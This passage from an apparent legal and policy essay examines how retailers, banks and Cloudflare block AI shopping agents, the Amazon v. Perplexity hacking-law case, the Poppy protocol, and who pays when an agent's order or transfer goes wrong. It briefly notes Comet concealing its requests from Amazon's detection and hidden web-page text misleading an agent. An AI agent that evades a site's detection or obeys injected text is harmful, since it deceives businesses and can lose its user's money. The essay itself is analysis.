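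Honest identification is no longer enough to get an agent past these settings. Cloudflare used to allow every "Verified" bot, one whose operator represents it truthfully and does not abuse its access. Under the new rules, a verified bot gets access only if the site owner's settings allow its category. Unverified bots are still blocked by default. Owners can change all of these settings, so the defaults matter most on sites whose owners ignore them.

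### Testing the reasons for refusal

Banks' best argument for blocking agents is fraud. Hunton notes that an agent with the customer's password defeats multi-factor authentication by design and leaves no separate record of what it did. Criminals already run phishing campaigns with fake agents. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a safeguard called Sentinel, which allows or blocks each action Muse suggests or sends it to the user for approval. But a bank that sees only a login has to rely on Meta's assurance that Sentinel works. These risks justify banning shared passwords, but not refusing an agent that comes through a separate channel with a spending cap. The fraud argument is also much weaker for a retailer that takes returns.

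The scale of the problem is also unclear. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that the firm blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move clients' money. That is a tiny number for a large broker, but it covers the first weeks of a new product, and one successful theft could be costly.

Liability explains less of Chase's decision to block agents than it seems to. If the bank's new terms prove enforceable when they take effect on 1 January 2027, customers will bear most of the loss from agents they let in, and Chase could take the same approach as Wells Fargo. Chase blocks agents anyway. It may doubt that the terms are enforceable, with some reason, because regulators have indicated that the law on customer authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

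Resy cites the strain on its systems. The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* cites Cloudflare's chief executive as saying that bot traffic overtook human traffic on the internet in June 2026. That total includes every kind of bot, so it does not show how much load comes from agents running errands. An agent comparing heaters for a tenant may well open more pages than the tenant would. A limit on requests would deal with the extra load, and Resy's exception for ChatGPT and Claude suggests that it can handle agents it knows.

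United gives a more precise reason for barring agents. Passengers must personally confirm at check-in that their baggage contains no prohibited items, such as explosives, and software cannot do this for them. This is a good reason to stop an agent at check-in, but not to stop it from looking up fares, which United's rules also forbid.

Companies seldom volunteer commercial reasons for refusing agents, but Amazon told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. Those pages also carry advertising, a business that Modern Retail put at $56 billion in 2025, and ads do not tempt software. Perplexity has accused Amazon of refusing agents for this reason. A site like Yelp gives away information and earns money from attention, so losing human visitors is a serious problem, and charging agents for access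 is a fair response. Amazon's case is weaker because it also earns money when an agent buys something.

Banks have a similar worry about losing cheap deposits. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could move money from current accounts that pay about 0.1% to alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, the customer would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. By one estimate, this would cost banks $47 billion a year. Banks have a legitimate interest in stable deposits, which fund their lending, but customers are already allowed to move their money themselves. A bank that refuses agents for this reason is relying on customers failing to do so.

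Several of the companies that refuse outside agents also offer their own. Schwab has launched an assistant called Charley, and Delta is testing Concierge with members of its loyalty programme. In May, Amazon replaced its assistant Rufus with Alexa for Shopping. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports that more than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* reports that Amazon credited Rufus with about $10 billion in extra annualised sales. An in-house agent is easier to secure, so having one does not prove bad faith, but it does give the company a reason to keep refusing outside agents after the security problem is resolved.

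Amazon's own behaviour as a buyer looks inconsistent with its demand that agents respect a shop's decision. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that Sarah Burzio, a stationery seller who does not sell on Amazon, found around Christmas 2025 that Amazon had copied her product listings and that its Buy for Me tool was placing orders with her. The Decoder's *Amazon's AI shopping tool lists products without seller permission* reports that Amazon replied to such complaints by saying sellers could opt out by email. Meta could let Amazon opt out in the same way, but it refused when Amazon asked, so it looks inconsistent too.

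### Whether refusing an agent refuses the customer

Meta responds to the blocks by arguing that a business that rejects a personal agent rejects the customer behind it. The argument has some merit, because the tenant would pay the same price for the same heater, delivered to the same address. It would also seem absurd for a shop to turn away a shopper's human assistant.

But Amazon has refused only one way of buying, and the tenant can still buy the heater by hand. Amazon has an interest in how people shop because it uses the shop to sell them other things. The comparison with a human assistant also leaves out Meta, which has its own commercial interests. Its assistant helps millions of shoppers choose, which gives Meta an influence over sales that no individual's helper has. Meta has promised to keep Muse's conversations away from its advertising systems, but The Next Web's *Meta launches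 Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* points out that for now this is a policy rather than a technical barrier.

Meta (2026) reports that more than a million businesses use its Business Agent to deal with customers. The company therefore gains when both shops and shoppers hand their conversations to software. From January 2026, Meta barred rivals' general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's, from WhatsApp's channel for businesses, partly because of the load they placed on its systems, according to Claw Times. European regulators opened an antitrust investigation, eWEEK's *Meta Turns to AI for Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* reports. The ban differs from refusing an agent acting for a customer, because it excluded companies distributing a chatbot. Even so, people who liked using ChatGPT on WhatsApp could have told Meta that it was refusing them.

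Meta's interest is a reason to judge the argument apart from who supplies the agent, but it does not make the argument wrong. That means asking whether a shop would have good grounds to refuse the same order from an agent that earned nothing by steering the tenant. If the order is for a heater, it is hard to see what those grounds would be.

### Partnerships and an open protocol

Meta has signed agreements that let Muse buy from Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. A tenant who uses Muse can order a heater from Best Buy but not from Amazon. To shop at Target, the tenant would need an agent from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Target itself. When news sites began blocking AI browsers, the technology writer M.G. Siegler suggested in *AI is Breaking the Browser's Back* that web use might fragment depending on which business deals each tool's maker had struck.

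Separate deals favour large companies on both sides. According to the documentation for AP2, Google's payment protocol, merchants would have to build and maintain several integrations, which small businesses can hardly afford. A new agent supplier with no bargaining power would have an even harder time. Even large companies' deals do not always work smoothly. Amazon and OpenAI became partners in 2026, yet users have reported that OpenAI's Dots cannot operate on Amazon's site.

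Common standards could replace some of these deals. The Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google and Shopify developed with several retailers, gives agents and shops a shared way to find out what the other supports. Handa (2026) lists Amazon and Meta among the companies involved, so Amazon is helping to build a shared standard for agents in the same month that it blocked one.

The Personal Agent Protocol, known as Poppy, addresses the dispute over Muse more directly. Meta and Sierra, which makes customer service AI, announced it on 6 October with partners including Walmart, Shopify and Stripe. Version 1.0 followed on 13 November. According to *Bret Taylor*, Sierra's page of posts by its co-founder, the protocol is enabled for every Muse user and every Shopify merchant.

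Under Poppy, the tenant's agent would start on the retailer's website, find out what it offers agents, and ask as a guest whether the heater is in stock. To order through an account, the tenant would sign in on the retailer's page and choose whether the agent may only read the account or also change things. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* explains that the retailer decides whether the agent then uses its web pages, a programming interface or the retailer's own agent. Under the October plans, finer limits on particular actions and payment without sharing card details might be added later.

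This meets Amazon's complaint that agents conceal their identity, and it removes the banks' objection to shared passwords if the customer signs in on the bank's own page. It also lets a small supplier's agent identify itself in the same way as Meta's. A company can still refuse agents or admit only the ones it likes. OpenAI and Visa are among the 35 further design partners that joined in October, and Volny.cz also lists Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Bank of America still wants a person to approve every outgoing payment.

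## Whether a ban on agents can be enforced in court

When a company's technical blocks fail, it can ask a court to keep an agent out. Amazon has pursued this further than any other company, suing Perplexity over the AI assistant in the Comet browser. Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same software within five months, and the case is ongoing.

### Amazon's claim under the hacking statute

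Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not operate in the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label Comet's page requests, which would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). On 31 October 2025, a lawyer for Amazon told Perplexity to stop using Comet's agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued four days later (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025).

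Perplexity argued that Comet should have the same permissions as the people it acts for, because they have given it access to their own accounts. It also said that users' credentials stay on their own devices, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). That doesn't fully answer Amazon's allegation, described by Ballard Spahr (2026), that Comet sent private account information to Perplexity's servers. A user's password can stay on their laptop while a screenshot of an order page showing their address goes to Perplexity.

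The lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and on a similar Californian statute. The CFAA is a criminal law, but it also lets victims sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists what Amazon had to show, namely that Perplexity:

- intentionally accessed a computer;
- had no authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had;
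- obtained information by doing so;
- obtained it from a "protected computer", which in practice covers almost any computer connected to the internet;
- caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Perplexity disputed all five on appeal, PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports. The two courts came apart over the first two.

### Whose permission counts

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet*. On this view, a third party needs permission from both the customer and the website to use the customer's account, so the website can refuse even if the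 customer has agreed.

Chesney took this from *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (Ninth Circuit, 2016). Power Ventures ran a site that gathered a person's social networks in one place. With its users' permission, it used their Facebook accounts to send promotional messages to their friends. Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power Ventures carried on from other addresses. The Ninth Circuit held that all its access to Facebook after the letter was unauthorised. The court compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then arrives at the bank with a shotgun, whom the bank can throw out despite the friend's permission.

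Amazon's case against Perplexity looked much the same. Perplexity had its users' permission and carried on after receiving a clear letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the ruling as extending *Power Ventures* to AI agents.

Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. It barred Perplexity from using any AI agent in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and from creating or using accounts for that purpose, and it required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. Chesney refused Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond in case the order turned out to be wrong, but she delayed the order for a week so Perplexity could go to the Ninth Circuit. The Ninth Circuit then put the order on hold for the whole appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping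 Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports, so the ban never took effect.

### Who enters the website

Riley (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* that, at the appeal hearing in June, one of the judges worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction under a decades-old computer fraud law. On 4 August, the panel threw out the injunction. It held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so Perplexity did not need Amazon's authorisation. The panel did not decide whether a customer's permission is enough.

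The panel found that Perplexity did not contact Amazon's servers itself, because only the browser on the user's machine did that. It also rejected the theory that Perplexity entered through the assistant, because it saw the assistant as the user's tool. The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the panel held that software cannot be either, "[h]owever advanced" it is (quoted by Wilson Sonsini).

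Amazon had argued that the users were intermediaries between Perplexity and the store, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*. The argument has some merit, because when a tenant asks for a heater, Perplexity's servers choose which buttons to press. The panel accepted that Perplexity sends those instructions but held that sending them is not the same as entering Amazon's computers.

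The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were guilty of hacking, its users might be criminals for helping it, and the panel did not want that result for people who had asked software to do their shopping. I think this is the most persuasive part of the ruling, because a civil dispute between two companies is a poor occasion to decide that ordinary shoppers may have committed a crime.

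Finally, the panel found little sign that Amazon would suffer harm that money could not repair. Cooley notes that Amazon's evidence included the risk that the assistant would not pick the best price or product. That risk falls mostly on the customer, who can stop using the assistant.

*Power Ventures* is still good law. The panel distinguished it because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. An AI company that accesses a website itself would therefore still have to address Chesney's point about whose permission counts.

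### The amended complaint and the iPhone claims

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The appeal had concerned only the temporary order, so the case went back to the district court, where Amazon could still try to win at trial.

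*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's amended complaint, filed on 21 September, relied on contract law rather than hacking law. The complaint also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This accusation matters because the August ruling depended on Perplexity's servers having no direct contact with Amazon's.

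Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the new complaint. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's own employees had done, might be viable. That claim fits the Ninth Circuit's reasoning well. If the person using the assistant is the one who enters Amazon, an employee who uses it on Amazon for work has entered too, and Perplexity can hardly attribute that entry to an independent customer.

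On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported that the judge had dismissed some of Amazon's claims and let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. No other claims are known to have survived. The difference is most likely due to how the software works on each device. On a laptop, Comet itself loads Amazon's pages. If the iPhone version has Perplexity's servers load them instead, Perplexity contacts Amazon directly, which is the fact the Ninth Circuit found missing. Amazon's accusation about the servers supports this explanation, but the explanation is inferred from the August ruling and is not the judge's reported reasoning. Amazon has not won the surviving claims. They can proceed because they could succeed if Amazon proves the facts it alleges.

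### How the design of the software changes the result

Suppose the tenant asks two agents for the same heater. One runs in the browser on the tenant's laptop. The other runs on its supplier's servers, where it opens its own browser and logs in to the tenant's account.

| | Agent in the tenant's browser | Agent on the supplier's servers |
|---|---|---|
| How the page request reaches the shop | From the tenant's laptop | From the supplier's data centre |
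| What the supplier's servers do | Read screenshots and send instructions | Load the pages and press the buttons |
| Closest precedent | *Amazon v. Perplexity* | *Power Ventures* |
| Supplier's risk under the CFAA | Low, on the August reasoning | Higher, especially after a letter telling it to stop |
| How easily the shop can detect it | Hard | Easier, because the traffic comes from a data centre |
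| Whether it works with the laptop off | No | Yes |

Cooley advises that agents carry more risk if they do not use the customer's computer as a relay. It adds that a supplier could also be liable if it exercises more control over its agent than Perplexity did, wherever the agent runs. The court did not say how much control would be too much. Wilson Sonsini advises suppliers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit.

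The newest agents tend not to fit the description of Comet on which the Ninth Circuit relied. Muse has its own virtual machine, and Dots keep working unattended. The August ruling may therefore protect older agents better than the ones companies released a month later.

The distinction is also hard to defend as policy. The tenant wants the same heater in both cases, and the shop gets the same order. The rule also gives suppliers a reason to prefer the design that shops find harder to detect. But the distinction does follow from the statute, which Congress wrote to stop people breaking into computers, not to regulate shopping through agents.

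### Contract claims against customers and suppliers

The Ninth Circuit said that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left Amazon's terms for users alone. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* concludes that platforms may now have to rely on those terms and on technical measures.

A breach of contract claim is simplest against the customer, who agreed to the terms when opening the account, but it is worth almost nothing in court. If the tenant's agent buys a heater at the listed price, the shop has made a sale and would struggle to show a loss. Closing the tenant's account costs the shop much less than suing, and customers fear it more.

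Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether the shop could instead accuse the tenant of hacking, since the Ninth Circuit held that the user is the one who accesses the site. The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) makes such a claim unlikely to succeed. A police officer had looked up a number plate for money, and the court held that this did not break the CFAA because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. A tenant who accesses their own account through a forbidden helper is in a similar position. The tenant's position would be much worse if the shop had closed the account and the tenant found a way back in.

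To stop an agent from serving any of its users, a company has to sue the agent's supplier, which may never have agreed to the company's terms. The most useful precedent is LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ Labs, which copied data from public profiles. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held that copying public pages was probably not hacking. Later that year, the district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. LinkedIn could win on contract because hiQ had accepted the agreement. If Perplexity's employees used Amazon accounts for the company's work, that could matter for the same reason.

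### Tort, trademark and copyright claims

Without a contract, the shop can turn to tort, the law of civil wrongs. It could claim that the supplier interfered with the shop's contracts by knowingly leading customers to break them. A letter like Amazon's helps because a supplier that has received one can't say it didn't know about the terms. The shop would still have to prove that the interference harmed it, and its best argument is probably lost advertising revenue. Amazon would then have to argue openly that it loses money when customers don't see its ads.

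Another possible tort is trespass to chattels, which covers interference with movable property, including servers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent mass emails critical of Intel to its staff. The California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor impaired how they worked. An agent that opens 30 pages to compare heaters is unlikely to do either. Millions of agents might impair a shop's servers, but the shop would need evidence that agents were the cause.

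An older case, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), is more encouraging for shops. Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, with some continuing help from RMG, such as routing purchase requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. He wonders whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning means that Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers, or whether Amazon should beat Perplexity on other grounds. The two cases might be consistent if a supplier becomes responsible once it helps its users enough. But Goldman warns that nobody yet knows how much help is enough, and that finding out will be expensive for defendants.

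The software's effect on other people also matters. Software that buys up concert tickets leaves fewer for everyone else, but an agent that buys one heater doesn't cause that kind of shortage.

Trademark law would help a shop less, because a claim would at most change how the supplier advertises the agent. The shop could stop a supplier from using its name or logo in a way that suggests a partnership, but US law generally allows a company to name another truthfully to describe its own product. Amazon, for example, would find it hard to forbid a supplier from saying that its agent "works on Amazon" if that were true.

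Wilson Sonsini also mentions the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits people from getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A shop might argue that its bot checks are access controls and its product pages are copyrighted works. This argument would fit a news site behind a paywall much better than a shop whose product pages anyone can view.

### Technical blocks remain lawful

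The Ninth Circuit lifted an order against Perplexity but did not require Amazon to admit Comet, and Amazon blocked Muse about six weeks later. A shopkeeper may likewise make someone leave even if entering was not a crime. A duty to serve agents would have to come from other law, and some lawmakers have proposed bills to create one.

So a retailer can keep improving its detection while a supplier keeps avoiding it, without either necessarily breaking the CFAA. This outcome is unattractive because it rewards agents that are hard to recognise. Under the August ruling, a supplier gains nothing from being as open as Amazon asks.

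### What the friends of the court feared

Several organisations filed friend-of-the-court briefs supporting Perplexity. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University were concerned about the effect on journalists and researchers. For example, a researcher studying what a social network shows people may ask volunteers to install a browser extension or share access to their accounts. The platform may object even though the volunteers agree. If its objection were enough to make this hacking, a company could use the threat of prosecution to stop people from investigating it.

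The argument is strong because the same statutory language would govern both kinds of tool, whether or not anyone likes shopping agents. It also helps explain why the August ruling matters beyond Amazon. The ruling's protection is incomplete, though. An extension in a volunteer's browser resembles Comet, while a researcher's server that logs in with the volunteer's password looks more like *Power Ventures*. A platform can also still ban the tools in its terms and close the volunteer's account.

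The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also asked the court to reverse the injunction. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the AI research group EleutherAI backed its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Mozilla has a stake because the case concerns whether a browser's maker "accesses" the sites its users visit.

Goldman is more torn. If websites could turn any condition into a legal barrier, people would have to check their permission before each visit or risk being sued. But Amazon had made its wishes completely clear, and websites need some power to exclude so they can fend off attacks. He expects them to claim more of that power than they need. The briefs' arguments against the hacking claim are strong, but they don't resolve this conflict.

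### Computer misuse and unfair terms in the UK

A British court might not reach the Ninth Circuit's result. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. That computer can be the customer's own. A supplier whose servers steer the tenant's browser arguably causes the tenant's computer to perform a function, so it would matter less that the supplier never contacts the shop. The main question would then be whether the access was authorised, an issue on which Amazon did better in March. The Act makes access unauthorised unless someone entitled to control that kind of access has consented, and a retailer has a good claim to be that person. However, the Act creates criminal offences and gives the retailer no right to sue, and prosecutors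 have little reason to pursue a company for helping customers buy goods.

British consumer law gives the tenant a better argument. Under section 62 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. The tenant could argue that a ban on every agent does this, because English law ordinarily lets people act through others, the retailer may use as much software as it likes, and the tenant had no chance to negotiate.

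The retailer would reply that the tenant can still buy the heater without an agent and has lost only a convenience. It could also cite *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), in which the Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park. The court found that a reasonable motorist would have agreed to the term in a negotiation, because the charge kept spaces available for others and the motorist benefited from that.

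The result of the same test depends on the ban. A reasonable customer would probably agree not to give a bank password to outside software, since the rule protects the customer's own money. That customer is much less likely to agree never to use any agent in a shop, including one that identifies itself, stays within a spending cap and asks before it pays. A retailer would have a weak case if it could explain the ban only by its advertising revenue. Its case would be weaker still if a customer who broke the ban lost an account with a gift card balance in it.

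If the tenant won this argument, the retailer could no longer enforce the ban against the tenant or rely on a breach of it to close the account. But section 62 would not require the retailer to unblock the agent, because it only stops an unfair term from binding the consumer.

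## When an agent's act binds the person and the institution

Suppose the retailer accepts the tenant's agent, and the agent orders ten heaters when the tenant asked for one. The retailer wants payment for all ten, and nobody can sue the software for the mistake. Whether the tenant has to pay depends first on attribution, the legal rule for determining whose act the order was.

### Why the law usually treats software as a tool

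In 2024, the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, finished the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a model statute on contracts made by software that countries can adopt. Its official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes attribution as linking an action to a person rather than to the system that performed it. Attribution does not settle who pays, because the order for ten heaters can be the tenant's act even if the tenant has a defence, such as mistake.

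A human assistant would have a different legal relationship with the tenant than software does. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the standard American definition of agency, in which one person, the agent, agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Both must consent, and the agent owes the principal loyalty. Software cannot consent, so an authoritative 2006 summary of American agency law concluded that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, as Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes.

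A human assistant who orders ten heaters after a tenant asked for one has exceeded the authority the tenant gave. The order binds the tenant only if the tenant gave the shop reason to think the assistant could place it, which lawyers call apparent authority. Otherwise, the shop can usually claim against the assistant for wrongly implying they had permission. It can't make that claim against a program, so applying agency law unchanged to software could leave the shop with no one to recover its losses from.

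If the software is a tool, its user is responsible for what it does. A good reason for this rule is that the tenant chose the agent, benefits from it and can set its limits, while the shop sees only an order. The rule also gives shops a reason to accept agents, since few would want orders that the customer could disown whenever the software erred. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) defends the same view on the ground that bots only do what their deployers program them to do. That reason is weaker, because it describes language models poorly and the tenant programmed nothing.

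Some scholars would apply agency law more readily as software becomes more autonomous. But a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on control, so an operator might escape liability by failing to control its AI. Kolt identified this drawback, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses it.

Who "uses" an agent is less obvious when it runs on its supplier's servers. UNCITRAL would look for the person with the strongest link to the act, considering who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited. For the heaters, that person is almost certainly the tenant. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity does not help here, because it concerned who had entered a website.

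### A valid order and a duty to accept it

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Its main rule on software, which the Massachusetts General Court enacted as *Section 14*, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which covers electronic signatures, does not explain when an electronic agent's act is attributable to the person to be bound. UETA's official comments go further, stating that the intention to make a contract "flows from the programming and use of the machine", as quoted in Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

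Similarly, under Article 5 of UNCITRAL's model law, a party cannot challenge a contract solely because no person reviewed the software's actions. The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022) apply the same principle to automated decisions.

Like the E-SIGN Act, these rules protect an order from one kind of challenge once the shop has accepted it, but they do not require the shop to accept it. In English law, a product page is usually an invitation for customers to make offers, so the tenant's order is an offer that the shop may decline, and no contract exists until the shop accepts.

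UETA applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically. The Alaska Legislature's *An Act adopting the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2003) allows this agreement to be inferred from the circumstances, so a retailer with an online checkout could hardly deny having agreed. However, section 5 also lets a party that has agreed to one electronic transaction refuse others, and the party cannot waive that right by agreement. UNCITRAL's model law likewise does not require people to use automated systems in their contracts.

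A shop could go further and write a requirement for human involvement into its terms. Under UNCITRAL's guide, breach of such a requirement is a separate ground for denying an act legal effect. The shop would then argue that the tenant's order fails because it broke the terms, regardless of the rule on automation. This could let the shop unfairly honour agents' orders when prices fall and cancel them when prices rise. A court would probably be unsympathetic to a shop that knowingly accepted payment from an agent and later relied on the requirement.

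Businesses can negotiate these terms with each other. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, May 2026) includes clauses that let two companies list the "eligible" systems each may use. Under one option, a company that uses an unlisted system is still legally bound by the system's acts, must compensate the other side for any losses, and may lose the right to disown an unexpected result. Chase's new terms put its customers in a similar position, but they have no real chance to negotiate.

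### Ten heaters under three sets of rules

Suppose the tenant clearly asked for one heater, but the agent put ten in the basket at £80 each. The checkout showed a total of £800, and the agent confirmed the order. Nobody at the shop looked at it.

UETA attributes the order to the tenant. Section 10 lets individuals undo some errors they make when dealing with another party's electronic agent. The other party's system must have offered no chance to prevent or correct the error, and the individual must report it promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. This barely helps the tenant, because the tenant's own agent made the error and the checkout offered a chance to correct it. The tenant would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. American courts can release someone from a contract made by a one-sided mistake if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if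 enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An order for ten heaters is unusual for a household but normal for a landlord, so the tenant would probably have to pay.

Article 7 of UNCITRAL's model law also attributes the order to the tenant, even though the result was unexpected. Countries can choose to add Article 8, which stops the shop from relying on the order if the tenant could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that the tenant did not expect it. The tenant can probably meet the first condition, because people do not expect "one" to become "ten". The second is much harder to meet when only a computer handled the sale.

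UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to judge a person's state of mind when software acts, but left the matter to judges. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced the question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer knew or believed, found no plan to exploit a mistake, and held that the platform had no right to reverse the trades. Under that approach, the tenant would lose unless the shop had designed its checkout to profit from confused agents. Article 8 may help the tenant more, because it also covers what the shop should have known.

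The European Law Institute's model rules are the most favourable to the tenant. Article 22 limits attribution to the consumer when a digital assistant departs from reasonable expectations, and an assistant that multiplies an order by ten has probably done so. The tenant's case would be much weaker if the tenant had approved the £800 total. Article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers either confirm or object, or opt out entirely.

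The cost of protecting the tenant falls first on the shop, which did nothing wrong. At the European Law Institute's webinar, Sophia Tang questioned whether this was fair to traders, and Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some of the rules might be rigid enough to hold back innovation. Tang's objection has force if the loss stays with the shop, but *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* also covers suppliers' liability to third parties. The supplier is the best party to bear the loss because it can fix the fault for every user. The institute adopted the rules in April 2025, but they bind nobody until a legislature enacts them.

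The likely results change with the size and source of the error:

| What went wrong | UETA | UNCITRAL, with Article 8 | European Law Institute, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant typed "10" and the agent obeyed | Tenant probably pays | Tenant probably pays | Tenant probably pays |
| The agent turned one heater into ten | Tenant probably pays | Tenant pays unless the shop should have noticed | Tenant probably does not pay |
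| The agent ordered 10,000 heaters for a flat | Tenant has a good case for mistake | Tenant probably does not pay | Tenant does not pay |

Even if the order binds the tenant, UK law usually lets a consumer cancel an online order within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so the tenant could return the heaters and perhaps pay only the postage. Attribution therefore matters more for purchases the buyer cannot cancel. Proskauer gives the example of an agent that books a cheap hotel room in Queens for someone attending a conference in lower Manhattan. The UK cancellation right does not cover hotel bookings for fixed dates, and the US has no general right to cancel online purchases.

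A tenant who has to pay might try to recover the money from the agent's supplier. UNCITRAL's model law does not affect that claim. But Proskauer found that early suppliers' terms generally disclaimed responsibility for what their products did and even asked users to cover claims arising from their use. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms, for instance when the supplier hid them or they are grossly unfair. The tenant's claim would be stronger if the supplier had designed the agent to favour a shop that paid the supplier, since the error would reflect the supplier's aims more than the tenant's.

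### A transfer to the wrong account

If the agent tries to move £300 from the tenant's savings to the current account but enters a stranger's account number, payment law determines who bears the loss. UETA leaves bank transfers to other statutes.

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer can lose this protection by being grossly negligent with a password.

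If the tenant gave the agent a password, the bank will say it received a correct login and the agent was the tenant's tool. If a court agrees, the tenant authorised the payment. The bank also carried it out correctly, because it followed the account number it received. It must make reasonable efforts to recover the money but owes no refund. UK banks commonly check whether the payee's name matches the account, and an agent that clicks past a mismatch warning makes the tenant's position worse. The tenant can still claim the money from the stranger, who has no right to keep it but may have spent it.

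A delegation credential could move the loss to the bank. Suppose the bank had agreed to accept the agent's orders only for transfers between the tenant's two accounts. If it then let £300 go to a stranger, the tenant would have a strong argument that the payment was unauthorised. The agent made the same mistake in both cases, but here the bank failed to apply a limit it could check.

US law is harsher on a customer who shares a password. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers, in some cases to $50 if the consumer reports a lost card or stolen password within two business days. But the limit does not cover transfers made by someone to whom the consumer gave the means of access, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The bank therefore has a good argument that it owes the tenant nothing. If the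 law treats the agent as a tool, the tenant made the transfer, and if it treats the supplier as having made the transfer, the tenant gave the supplier access. Chase's clause on agents' errors may therefore add little to the Act, which also forbids banks to make customers waive their rights under it.

Fraud makes it less certain who bears the loss. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse many customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme is designed for cases where the fraudster deceived a person. If hidden text on a web page misleads the agent while the tenant is asleep, the tenant deserves the same protection, but the rules do not clearly provide it.

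### Air Canada's chatbot

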